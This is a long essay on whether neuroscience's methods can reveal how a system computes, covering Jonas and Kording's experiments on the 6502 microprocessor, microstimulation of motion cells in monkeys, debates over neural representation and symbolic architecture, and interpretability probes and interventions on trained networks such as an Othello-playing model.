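Unlike a calculator, a brain has no designers who can explain it, so neuroscientists infer what its states do from its wiring, the effects of damage, and recordings of its activity. These methods are hard to test because nobody knows the right answer for any brain. Jonas, in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, describes a circular problem in which scientists need the right data to judge their methods and tested methods to judge the data.

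Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to the 6502 microprocessor, treating it as if it were an animal. They simulated the chip starting up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they called its behaviours. Each simulation covered ten seconds of the game, enough to draw more than 250 frames. They could record or alter any of the chip's 3,510 transistors at any moment, which no one can do with the cells of a brain.

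### What the right answer would have been

The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals that turn parts of the chip on or off, and carries it out. For an addition, these signals turn on the arithmetic unit (which contains the adder) and the registers it works with. An electrical engineer can name each of these modules and explain how its outputs depend on its inputs.

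This explanation hardly mentions individual transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would lead someone towards it.

### Wiring and damage

Many neuroscientists hope to map every connection in a brain, and such a map already exists for the chip. Jonas and Kording's earlier paper *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014) describes an algorithm that sorts cells into types by their positions and connections. They ran it on the part of the chip that contains three registers, X, Y and S. It distinguished between transistors that store bits, transistors that mostly serve as inverters, and transistors that control when the registers exchange data with a shared set of wires.

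An engineer would recognise these groups. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the "types" reflect how the designers connected the transistors. The groups alone don't show what the registers are for or that the chip follows instructions. Still, the map was needed to build the simulator.

Jonas and Kording then damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

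| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published numbers add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The 186 transistors belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders. Damage to one of them can stop a single game because that game's start-up code depends on a circuit that the other two games don't require. None of the transistors was designed for Donkey Kong, since the chip dates from 1975 and the game from 1981. Yet some of them would count as Donkey Kong transistors by a kind of reasoning applied to brains, in which damage that abolishes one behaviour and spares the others can suggest that the damaged part is specialised for that behaviour.

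The test can also miss important damage. A fault that made the score go up by six points instead of five would probably leave the first frame intact, and the transistor responsible would count as having no effect.

Damaging one part at a time is especially misleading when parts can stand in for each other. Suppose a network scores 100 points as long as either of two units works, and 0 if both fail. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look useless. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, addressed this with the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. To calculate it, one removes the units in many different orders and averages how much the score drops when each unit is removed. Here, removing a unit lowers the score by 100 points if the other unit has already gone and by nothing otherwise, so each unit gets a value of 50.

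Fakhar and Hilgetag applied this measure to a small network they had evolved to play Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person. Silencing one unit hardly affected the score, yet that unit ranked first when they combined lesions. Cutting only the unit's connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion, even though silencing the unit also removes that connection. Perhaps the unit sends harmful signals when it can't inhibit itself but sends none when it is silenced.

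These results suggest that combined lesions are more informative than single ones. But nobody knew in advance what procedure the network followed, so the ranking can't be checked against a known answer. The ranking also shows only how much each unit matters, not what it does.

### Recordings of activity

Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by what makes it fire most. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and compared each transistor's recent spike rate with the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, and some of these were most active at one particular level. Yet Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five they showed was directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. They suspected that the tuning came from differences between stages of the game. For example, if the screen is mostly dark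 while the program is running a certain routine, every transistor the routine uses heavily will seem tuned to darkness.

They also looked at 64 transistors together for a tenth of a second. Almost every pair was only weakly correlated, but treating the transistors as independent gave badly wrong predictions about how many would spike together. A group can be strongly related even when its pairs are not. For example, if two bits are random and a third is 1 only when exactly one of them is 1, no pair is correlated, but any two determine the third. Neuroscientists have found weakly correlated pairs within strongly correlated groups in brains too, and often hope to learn from this pattern how neurons interact. The chip produced remarkably similar statistics, although its parts interact in a very simple way.

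Many brain recordings measure the combined activity of a whole region. When Jonas and Kording averaged the switching in different regions of the chip, each region had its own rhythms, and the signal weakened at higher frequencies roughly as it does in brains. Some scientists take this decline as a sign that a brain organises itself into a state between order and disorder. It is hard to believe that a processor does the same. A program that repeats a loop will produce a rhythm in whatever circuits it uses, but the rhythm doesn't contribute to the computation. Jonas and Kording admit they had expected much sharper peaks at particular frequencies.

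They used the same regional signals to estimate which parts of the chip influence which others, with a method called Granger causality. One region "Granger-causes" another if its past activity helps predict the other's activity better than the other's own past does alone. Some results were correct, such as the influence of the registers on the accumulator, but others were wrong. In Donkey Kong, two parts of the decoder seemed to communicate, although they work independently. In Pitfall, the analysis missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

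Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, measured how often such estimates go wrong for single transistors. They changed the state of one transistor at a time and recorded which others changed almost immediately. In one stretch of Donkey Kong, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs of transistors had a causal link. They also tried to find the links from recordings alone, and scored each method from 0 to 1. A method scores high only if it finds most of the true links without adding many false ones. Guessing would score about 0.01 when links are that rare. Correlation and Granger causality both averaged 0.13.

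Wang and Kording trained a neural network on known links from half of the chip's transistors. It averaged 0.48 on the other half and did about as well on the other two games. So recordings contain much more causal information than the standard methods extract. However, the network needed a large set of known causes to learn from, and even a perfect list of links between transistors would be more like a wiring diagram than an explanation of the instruction cycle.

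The last method reduces thousands of recordings to a few underlying signals that can be combined in different proportions to approximate each recording. Jonas and Kording chose six signals because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 known signals in the chip. Two of the six closely followed the chip's clock, which synchronizes its parts, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

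This was probably the most successful of the analyses, because the clock and the read-write signal are important to how the machine works. But Jonas and Kording could identify them only because they already had a list of known signals for comparison. The clock also ticks the same way whatever the program is doing, so finding it reveals very little about the computation.

### Why the instruction cycle stayed hidden

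Most of these methods look for a fixed role for each part, or average its activity over many instructions. In a processor, the same adder may add points to a score at one moment and help work out a memory address at the next, depending on an instruction that came from memory. Wang and Kording found that changing one transistor affected many others at one moment and hardly any at another, although they thought signals from the graphics chip might partly explain this.

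Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip executed. If it only added, for instance, damage to the adder would show up as wrong sums. They also say they could have looked for adders if they had known the chip had them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) emphasizes this point more, arguing that the study had all the data it needed but lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs.

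### Tracking brightness and representing it

The tuned transistors carry information about the screen, since someone who watched one could guess the brightness of the latest pixel better than chance. In Harding's terms, they meet the condition of information but not the condition of use, because nothing in the machine reads their switching rates as a measure of the screen's brightness. By contrast, when the program sends the graphics chip a byte to set a colour, the chip responds by making part of the screen brighter or darker.

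A lesion won't reliably distinguish these cases. Damaging a tuned transistor may well change the brightness of the screen, but so would damaging any of the 1,560 transistors that all three games need, because there is no picture without it. A better test is an interchange intervention, which replaces the state's value with the one it has for a brighter pixel. If the state represents the pixel's brightness, this should make the pixel brighter and change nothing else. The colour byte should pass this test. The same intervention on a tuned transistor would more likely disrupt the instruction in progress. Jonas and Kording didn't try this, so these predictions rest on what engineers know about the machine.

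In trained networks, too, a unit's activity can differ from its contribution to the output. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* describes a network that learned to predict a chaotic series of numbers. The unit with the smallest weight on its connection to the output fluctuated a great deal, but its contribution hardly varied. The contribution of the unit with the largest weight varied much more, even though that unit fluctuated only faintly. Someone who recorded only the units' activity could easily misjudge which one was important.

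Suppose an interchange test showed that the colour byte determines the colour of an alien in Space Invaders. Part of the byte's content would still be unsettled, because the byte could represent either the brightness of some dots or the appearance of an alien.

The score would have been harder to find than the colour. The 3,510 transistors in the study are all in the processor, but the Atari keeps a game's variables in memory on a separate chip. A score passes through the processor only briefly, when the program updates or displays it. Jonas and Kording also recorded only the start of each game, with nobody playing, so the score probably didn't change, and a constant score can't correlate with the activity of any transistor.

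A researcher who recorded the memory during play might notice a byte that goes up whenever a shot hits an alien, but only if she had thought to keep track of hits. The study therefore gives no reason to doubt that the machine stores a score. Someone who wrote a new value into the right byte would still see it on the screen. Similarly, if neuroscientists used only these methods and found nothing in the brain that looked like a belief, that would be only weak evidence that brains have no beliefs.

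### Whether the chip is a fair test

One objection is that a processor is a poor stand-in for a brain because it is built to run any program. All three games use the same transistors, and the contents of the machine's memory determine which one it plays. *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor? Is that a relevant question?* (2017), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, argues that this division between hardware and software is an important difference from brains, and that Jonas accepts the difference but mostly dismisses it. Learning changes the connections between neurons, so damage to a brain could in principle remove something specific to one skill, which damage to the processor could not do.

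Jonas and Kording agree that caution is needed in generalising from processors to brains. But they point out that the chip should have been the easier case, because it is small, has one type of transistor and contains no randomness. They add that brains also have parts that can switch their inputs and outputs, and that even well-studied brain areas contain cells with very different responses. They see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains.

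That last claim is stronger than their results support. The experiment shows that a tuning curve or a rhythm can appear in a part that is unrelated to the variable in question, so neither is enough to show that a neuron represents something. It doesn't show how often this happens in brains, where evolution and learning may have made individual cells more specialised.

Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University told Communications of the ACM that a few neuroscientists' failure to work out a chip isn't comparable to what a whole field might achieve over decades with specialised tools and theories. He agreed that data aren't enough, and compared neuroscience to astronomy before Kepler and Newton, when people had recorded the planets' motions without understanding them. Jonas and Kording also want better theories, and say that the right hypothesis about a system's structure would be fairly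 easy to test. But they worry that, unless the brain is quite simple, it has far too many possible models for scientists to find the right one by guessing.

Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, objects that the study left out a powerful kind of experiment: stimulating small groups of parts directly. One could set the voltages on a single transistor to learn how it works, then do the same with a few transistors to discover the logic gates. A gate with two inputs has only four input combinations to try. Stimulating larger groups would reveal the adder and then the other modules, and the wiring diagram would show how they fit together.

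This experiment would probably work on the chip and get much closer to the engineers' explanation than anything Jonas and Kording tried. But the experimenter has to know which transistors to group together, and Benster admits that nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether it has a hierarchy of this kind. Jonas and Kording similarly say that someone who already understood how the chip encodes binary numbers might find an adder by isolating part of it. Even then, the experiment would show only which input voltages produce which output voltages, not whether the sums are scores.

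Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that trained networks are better test cases than chips. Researchers can record and alter everything in them, as they can in the simulated 6502, but the networks are more like brains because their units add up weighted inputs and work in parallel. Lindsay also counts it as an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network does its task. Researchers who already know the answer may think a method led them to it when they partly relied on what they knew. This is a reasonable worry about the chip study, in which Jonas and Kording picked the six signals by hand and matched them to a list they already had.

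When the answer isn't known, researchers need another way to tell whether a method has worked. Lindsay proposes using the method to form a hypothesis about how the network does its task, predicting what a new alteration to the network would do, and then making that alteration. The brightness-tuned transistors would quickly fail this test. If one of them signaled how bright the next pixel should be, making it switch faster or slower should change that pixel predictably.

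## Experiments on brains

Some cells in monkeys' brains have passed a test of this kind, unlike the chip's brightness-tuned transistors. When neuroscientists stimulate cells that respond to motion, the monkeys' reports change as the cells' tuning predicts.

### Motion cells in monkeys

More than 90% of the neurons in MT, a small area towards the back of a monkey's brain, each fire most when something moves in a particular direction. Neurons that respond most to the same direction sit together in columns. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes three kinds of experiment that test whether monkeys rely on these neurons to judge motion.

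The monkeys watched a patch of flickering dots for a second or two. Some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, while the others jumped about at random. The monkeys then reported the direction by looking at one of two lights, and got a drink if they were right. The task was harder when fewer dots moved together.

The experimenters recorded from single neurons during the task. To compare a neuron with the monkey, they imagined an observer who sees only the spikes of that neuron and of an imaginary twin that prefers the opposite direction, and who always picks the preferred direction of whichever fired more. In one session, this observer would have been right 82% of the time when 4.4% of the dots moved together, while the monkey needed 6.1% to be right as often. The neuron and its twin therefore carried slightly more information about the direction than the monkey's choices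 showed.

This doesn't show that the monkey used the information. Newsome and colleagues also injected a toxin that destroyed a small part of MT on one side. The monkey then needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge motion in the affected half of its visual field. It did as well as before in the other half, and it could still judge the orientation of faint stripes. But with practice it recovered within a week. A monkey that lost all of MT on one side also improved but never fully recovered, so other parts of the brain can partly take over judging motion.

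Newsome and colleagues point out that the effects of the damage could be explained if MT only gives a general boost to another area that contains the real direction signals. Electrical stimulation makes this unlikely. They placed an electrode among neurons that responded most strongly to the same direction of motion, and on half of the trials they passed a weak current through it while the dots were visible. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of such experiments, explains that the artificial signal should combine with the one from the eyes, which may produce more natural activity than current alone. Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues (1992), in *Microstimulation in visual area MT*, used displays that the monkeys could barely judge, so a small extra signal could change the decision. The current shifted the monkeys' choices towards the direction that the neurons near the electrode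 responded to most strongly, which a general boost would not be expected to do.

The electrode activated a cluster of cells, so the result doesn't show that any single cell is a vehicle, but it does bear on the level of description. The current came in regular pulses, 200 a second, while neurons normally fire at irregular intervals. If an artificial rhythm can shift a judgement in the predicted direction, whatever uses MT's output probably doesn't need one exact sequence of spikes. List and Menzies needed evidence of this kind for their claim that a monkey's intention, rather than the particular firing sequence behind it, makes the difference to where its arm goes.

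### What the stimulated cells represent

A monkey might report "right" more often because the dots seem to move right, or because it has become readier to look right, so a shift in choices doesn't settle what the cells represent. Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) stimulated a different area, LIP, during a similar task. They picked cells that stay active while a monkey remembers a place it is about to look at. Stimulation made the monkeys choose the light in that place more often and more quickly, and choose the other light more slowly.

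One way to separate these is to ask the monkey a different question. *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex* describes a site in another motion area whose cells preferred both clockwise rotation and rightward movement. Stimulation made the monkey answer "clockwise" more often when the display rotated, and "right" more often when it moved sideways. The monkey had four possible answers, so a bias towards one of them can't explain both results. However, this was a single example site.

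Another experiment tested whether cells in MT signal "rightward" or something more specific, such as "rightward and near". Monkeys viewed two transparent sheets of dots that moved in opposite directions and looked like the front and back of a turning cylinder. The cylinder seems to turn one way or the other depending on which sheet looks nearer. A signal that meant only "rightward" wouldn't favour either direction of turning, because one sheet moves right whichever way the cylinder turns. A signal that meant "rightward and near" would favour one of them. *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* concludes that cells with this combined preference influence which way the monkey sees the cylinder turn.

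*Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* reports on stimulation at 102 sites in three monkeys. Even when the monkeys were judging only direction, the effect of stimulation depended on how strongly the cells at a site were also tuned to depth. Cells can therefore carry the same information about direction but influence the judgement differently.

Interventions can narrow down content a good deal, but only among the alternatives that experimenters test. All of these displays used dots on a screen, for instance, so the results don't show whether the cells represent moving objects or moving patches of light.

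### Reading many cells together

A neuron's firing usually depends on several things at once. Suppose one cell fires more when the dots move right, another fires more when they move left, and both fire more when the dots are bright. The spike counts below are invented.

| Dots | Right-preferring cell | Left-preferring cell | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint, moving right | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| Bright, moving right | 40 | 20 | +20 |
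| Faint, moving left | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Bright, moving left | 20 | 40 | −20 |

If the right-preferring cell fires 20 times, the dots could be faint and moving right or bright and moving left. The other cell is ambiguous in the same way. But the right-preferring cell's count minus the other's is positive only when the dots move right. A rule like this, based on a weighted sum of the cells' firing, is a linear decoder. Neuroscientists fit such decoders to recordings of many cells to find out what information the cells jointly carry.

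If some later part of the brain responds to the difference between the two cells, the vehicle for direction is a relation between them, and neither cell has that content alone. The decoder can't show that any part of the brain responds to that difference. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, argues that researchers use the word "representation" in at least three ways, and that a successful decoder is enough for only two of them.

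Some researchers call any state that carries information about something a representation of it. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Others also require that the information be relevant to a task and that some plausible reader could extract it. The signals leaving the eye contain enough information to identify a cat, but a linear decoder can't extract it. The decoder can extract it from activity in later visual areas. Processing can't add information about what is in front of the eye, so these areas have the same information in a more usable form.

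A third group, like Harding, reserves the word "representation" for states that the system uses. Baker and colleagues give the stimulation of MT as an example. Another example is the fusiform face area, which responds to faces. Stimulating it produces face-like experiences, and damage to it impairs face recognition but not other visual abilities.

The choice of meaning also affects what counts as a mistake. People sometimes see a face in an electric socket. If the face area responds the same way to both, on the first meaning it correctly represents "face or socket", which is Fodor's disjunction problem again. Someone who assumes that the area's function is to recognise people can call this a misrepresentation, but has to justify that assumption. On the third meaning, a researcher looks for the state that made the person behave as though a face were there. Stimulating MT can produce this sort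 of error, since the monkey gets no drink if the current makes it choose the wrong direction.

At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster what they meant by "representation" in their own thinking and in their published work. Some thought in terms of use but published in terms of usable information, and others thought in terms of usable information but published in terms of information alone. Nobody reported the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that a paper's claim that a brain area "represents" something may have weaker evidence behind it than its authors believe.

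*Cognitive experience alters cortical involvement in goal-directed navigation* reports that whether mice needed two particular areas of the cortex for a navigation task depended on their previous training. Activity in those areas also differed with training. But the paper cites earlier sensory studies in which learning changed whether an area was necessary without changing its activity, perhaps because other areas had begun using its output differently. A decoder applied to that activity would give the same result before and after such learning, even though the animal relied on the area at only one of those times.

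### When the cells change

A population of neurons can also continue to support the same behaviour while the roles of individual cells change. *Probing Cortical Activity During Head-Fixed Behavior* describes experiments in which mice ran through a virtual maze and had to remember which way to turn. As a mouse ran, cells in the posterior parietal cortex, which receives signals from several senses, fired in a sequence that depended on which way it was going to turn. Driscoll and colleagues found in 2017 that this pattern was mostly stable within a day but reorganised over weeks, with some cells changing more than others, although the mice were still performing the same task. Neuroscientists call this change representational drift.

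A change in which cells carry a mouse's plan to turn left looks a little like moving a variable to another memory address. If a programmer moves SCORE to a different location and changes every instruction that refers to it, the game plays exactly as before. Many computers do something similar while a program is running, using a table that translates the program's addresses into physical ones. The score is still the same variable because every routine that uses it can still access it. Perhaps the mouse's plan is likewise the same state from week to week, even if different cells carry it.

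But a computer copies the whole byte exactly and updates its table of addresses. In the mice, cells changed gradually and to different degrees, and nobody has found anything in the brain that works like such a table. Other brain areas read these cells through particular connections, which stay in place unless something changes them.

The readers might cope in two ways. Suppose an area adds up the firing of ten cells that are active before left turns. If one cell gradually falls silent while another of the ten fires more, the total stays the same and the reader needn't change. The total is then a stable vehicle at a higher level than the cells. But if an eleventh cell takes over, the reader has to form or strengthen a connection to it. Both the vehicle and its reader have then changed, and only the role they play together persists. The reorganisation that Driscoll and colleagues found doesn't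 by itself show which of these happens.

It is also uncertain what the cells represent. Krumin, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Decision and navigation in mouse parietal cortex*, recorded from the same part of the brain while mice used what they saw to choose a path through a virtual environment. The mouse's position and the direction it was facing predicted the cells' activity well. Replacing direction with the mouse's decision made the predictions worse, and adding the decision improved them only slightly. If this is also true of Driscoll's mice, then when a cell seems to stop representing "left", the cause might partly be a small change in the mouse's path.

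### Whether the brain has the hardware for software

The comparison between drift and a moved variable fails because brains don't seem to have memory addresses. In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini (2025) makes a much more general argument of this kind against Jerry Fodor's view that people think in sentences of an internal code, which the brain processes much as a digital computer processes its data.

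Defenders of this view have often replied to neuroscientists that neurons only implement the code, so facts about neurons can't count against it. Piccinini says this reply leaves out the architecture, a level between a procedure and the material that carries it out, which consists of the processors and memories and the way they are organised. People have built the same computer architecture from relays, vacuum tubes and integrated circuits, but in each case the parts had to be arranged to act as logic gates. So even if a program can run on many materials, they must be arranged into a suitable architecture. The brain doesn't run Fodor's code if it has nothing that works like the architecture that code requires.

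Piccinini thinks the evidence against that architecture is overwhelming. Because a spike either happens or doesn't, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled it in 1943 as a 1 and its absence as a 0. But the absence of a pulse in a computer is a definite 0 only because a clock divides time into steps, and neurons have no common clock of that precision. Spikes affect other cells mainly through their rate and timing, which vary by degrees, and they don't occupy ordered places in a string.

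Memory also works differently in brains than in the 6502. When the 6502 adds five to the score, the byte moves from memory through the adder and back, leaving the adder unchanged. Brains seem to store much of what they learn in the strengths of the connections between neurons. Those connections also process signals, and can change while doing so. Piccinini finds no separate store from which a brain could fetch an arbitrary item by its address, as a stored program would require.

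One possible exception is RNA, a molecule inside cells that has a digital structure because it is a string made of four kinds of unit. Akhlaghpour showed in 2022 that operations similar to those in cells could in principle make RNA into a universal computer. Piccinini replies that this doesn't show that brains use it as one. The result of any RNA computation would also have to be converted into spikes before it could affect the rest of the brain, and the conversion would lose the digital format.

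Piccinini still accepts that brains compute and have representations. He argues that what matters about spikes is largely independent of the chemicals that produce them, so other materials could do the same job. Brains can therefore be described at a higher level than chemistry, but that description doesn't include a program separate from the machinery.

### A virtual machine made of neurons

Two readers of Piccinini's paper raised nearly the same objection. One kind of machine can run on top of another, as when the 6502 chip runs SWEET16 and behaves like a sixteen-bit processor. Perhaps large groups of neurons, however noisy and variable, together form a machine that handles symbols. If so, looking for digital codes in single neurons would be like searching the chip for SWEET16's registers.

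Piccinini answers that a virtual machine, in the computing sense, consists of instructions and data in a digital computer's memory, together with their execution. SWEET16 works because the 6502 can already store bytes at addresses and fetch them. Anyone who says that the brain runs a virtual machine is therefore assuming that the brain has this kind of architecture, which is the point in dispute.

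This deals with SWEET16, but one reader made a claim that doesn't depend on stored programs, that the brain's continuous activity might map cleanly onto the separate states of a symbol-processing machine at some higher level. The 6502 shows that this can happen. It is built directly from transistors whose voltages vary continuously, and it is digital because its circuits treat a whole range of voltages alike.

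Piccinini has a better argument against this version. Getting continuous parts to behave digitally takes exact wiring, a precise clock and circuits that control when each part acts, so that the machine can ignore intermediate states. He sees no sign of these in brains. Neurons' connections are partly ordered and partly random, and the activity of large groups of neurons still seems to vary by degrees. One reader replied that existing methods might miss a digital architecture, as they largely did in the experiment on the 6502. Piccinini points out that another team reverse-engineered that chip with finer methods, and that the chance of having missed a digital architecture is not evidence that brains have one.

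The virtual machine defence is coherent but still lacks the evidence it needs. Judging by the tests for causal closure, researchers could look for distinct states of whole groups of neurons that follow their own rules. Papadimitriou and colleagues (2020) have shown that groups of idealised spiking neurons could carry out any computation a digital computer can. Piccinini considers their model too unlike real brains to be strong evidence, and it shows at most that such a higher level is possible.

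People clearly do something like this in one situation, when they follow explicit instructions. Anyone who added 00000101 to 00100101 column by column, carrying the 1s, used the same procedure as the 6502's adder. Piccinini accepts that people can follow any instructions they can memorise, until they run out of memory, and that some neural systems may approximate digital computation when they do. But following instructions in this way is slow, easy to disrupt, and usually depends on having learned them in an ordinary language, so it would be odd to infer that a monkey judges moving dots in the same way.

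### Brains and steam engines

Some critics think it is a mistake to compare the brain to a computer. The philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed comparing it instead to the governor that James Watt designed for the steam engine. Two weighted arms hang from a spindle that turns with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, and when it slows down, they drop and open the valve again. An equation relating the arms' movement to the engine's speed describes this without any reference to representations. Van Gelder thought that similar equations might explain the brain as well.

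One reply is that the equation doesn't explain why Watt put the arms there. Their angle varies with the engine's speed, and the linkage uses the angle to set the valve, so the angle stands in for the speed. While the arms are moving, working out the engine's speed also requires their velocity and acceleration. This reply seems right, but it supports only part of the comparison with computers. The governor uses a vehicle with content, in the third of Baker and colleagues' senses, but it has no symbols, stored instructions or program.

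A different criticism is that a brain doesn't compute just because a computational model fits it, any more than Piccinini's galaxies do. *On Facing up to the Semantic Challenge* discusses Rick Grush's answer that a brain really computes only if its states also correspond to things in the animal's environment and stand in for them. The essay objects that this answer is incomplete, because brains also represent things such as brown, and brown objects may have no physical property in common. What unites them depends partly on the visual systems of the animals that see them as brown.

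Motion is an easier case. The current in MT changes which light the monkey looks at, whether or not anyone is decoding its neurons. This is a reply to a critic who says that the scientist, not the monkey, treats a cell's firing as a sign of motion. The criticism might still apply to a decoder that only a scientist consults. Baker and colleagues agree that people can use brain activity in ways that have nothing to do with its role in the brain. A security system, for example, could identify someone by the electrical patterns from their scalp.

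## Experiments on trained neural networks

Researchers can read and overwrite every unit of an artificial network while it runs, so they can check whether the network itself uses a pattern they have decoded. This is much harder in a brain. People began arguing about what such patterns represent before anyone could run these checks on a large network.

### Patterns or symbols

In the 1980s the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued that a concept in a network is a pattern of activity across many units, and that each unit takes part in the patterns for many concepts. He placed these patterns below the level of symbols, and held that rules about symbols describe a network only approximately, much as Newtonian mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

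Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn replied in 1988 that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. We would expect this if both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, but a network of associated patterns might easily manage one without the other. If a network did have reusable parts, they said, it would be one way to build a symbol system, as transistors are one way to build a 6502. Schweizer, in *The Elimination of Meaning in Computational Theories of Mind*, reports Fodor's view that a network's resemblance to the brain leaves open whether the mind is a network at the level of its representations.

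If Smolensky was right, researchers who look inside a network that reasons well should find patterns that overlap and shift with context, and symbolic rules should only approximately describe what the network does. On Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, researchers should be able to replace the part that represents John with the part that represents Mary, and everything that used the first part should then use the second. The two predictions are partly compatible, because a pattern spread over many units could still be replaced as a whole.

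### Reading a state and changing it

The simplest way to look for a pattern is to train a small classifier, called a probe. Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model's activations distinguish nouns from verbs. They run the model on many sentences, record one layer's activations at each word, and label each recording "noun" or "verb". They train the probe on most of the recordings and test it on the rest.

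A probe's high score can be misleading because the probe itself learns. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task. They gave each word an arbitrary label, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing in the model's training would lead it to represent arbitrary labels, so a probe that succeeds must have memorised which word has which label. Suppose one probe scores 97% on nouns and verbs and 92% on the arbitrary labels, while another scores 95% and 60%. The second is better evidence about the model, despite scoring lower on nouns and verbs.

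Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is in the activations. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations and watch the output. They can remove a pattern, add more of it, or swap it for the pattern from another input. A swap is usually the most informative, because a proposed algorithm predicts exactly what the new output should be, whereas removing a pattern may just break the network.

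### Searching for a rotation

Swapping individual units can miss a variable that training has spread over several of them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. The first set of weights rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so each of the network's two units holds a mixture of both. The network adds the two units' values, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is above 0.

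Replacing the first input's value in (0, 1) with its value in (1, 1) makes both values 1, so the answer should be "true".

| | First unit | Second unit | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run on (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| Swap the first unit | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | false |
| Rotate back, swap, rotate again | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Swapping the first unit gives the wrong answer because the second unit still carries part of the old input. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees recovers the original 0 and 1. Changing the 0 to a 1 and then rotating the pair forward again gives activations that produce the right answer.

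Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance, so Geiger and colleagues search for it. They start with an arbitrary rotation, use it to make a swap, and compare the network's output with the algorithm's prediction. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch, while the network's weights stay fixed.

They applied this to the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects are alike, using a network that solved it perfectly, even for objects that were not in its training data. The table gives the proportion of first-layer swaps that had the predicted effect in a network with 16 units per layer. Guessing would score about 0.5.

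| Variables in the proposed algorithm | After the best rotation | Best match found among groups of units |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Which object came first | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Smolensky would have expected the scores in the right-hand column. The perfect score in the middle column fits Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, because the two comparisons behave as separate parts that can be swapped. These scores are probably somewhat inflated, because each is the best of three attempts and was measured on the examples used to train the rotation.

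The state for "the first pair matches" seems to record that the two objects match without recording what they are. Geiger and colleagues tested whether it was instead just a record of the two objects, which later layers then compared. They searched inside the state for a second rotation that would isolate the first object's identity, but swaps with this rotation scored only 0.51.

The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car", because a taxi is a car. In the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, a state perfectly matched a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But a second rotation split almost all of that state into separate records of the two words. Swapping the state between inputs had therefore transferred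 the records of both words, and later layers could have worked out the relation from them. So a perfect match doesn't show that the state represents the relation named in the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues also tried the search on networks with random weights. No rotation did better than guessing in small networks, but accuracy rose in networks whose inner layers were vastly larger than the input. They conclude that the search can't create new behaviour out of random structure, but the rise shows that even a rotation can fit chance patterns if it has enough units. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) later studied the language model Alpaca using a version of the search that also learns how much of the rotated space each variable occupies.

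### A network trained on Othello moves

The algorithm for comparing pairs came from psychologists. In another well-known experiment, researchers looked for a state that a network might have developed to track a game.

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over the opponent's discs that it traps. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on records of legal games, which listed only the squares where players had moved, with no description of the board or the rules. The model learned to predict legal moves almost without error.

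Li and colleagues used probes to predict the colour of the disc on each square from the model's activations. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with an extra layer, which can compute non-linear functions, were wrong only 1.7% of the time on the trained network, compared with about 26% on an untrained one. The researchers then altered the activations until a probe's output for one square changed to a different disc. This reduced the average difference between the model's predictions and the legal moves on the altered board from about 2.7 moves to about 0.1.

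Later the same year, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes could read the board with about 99% accuracy when trained to label discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The model predicts moves for both players, so what matters for the next move is whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's. A weighted sum can't combine ownership and turn in this way, so the earlier non-linear probes had probably been computing part of the colour themselves. Changing the model's activations along the linear directions also changed its predicted moves as expected.

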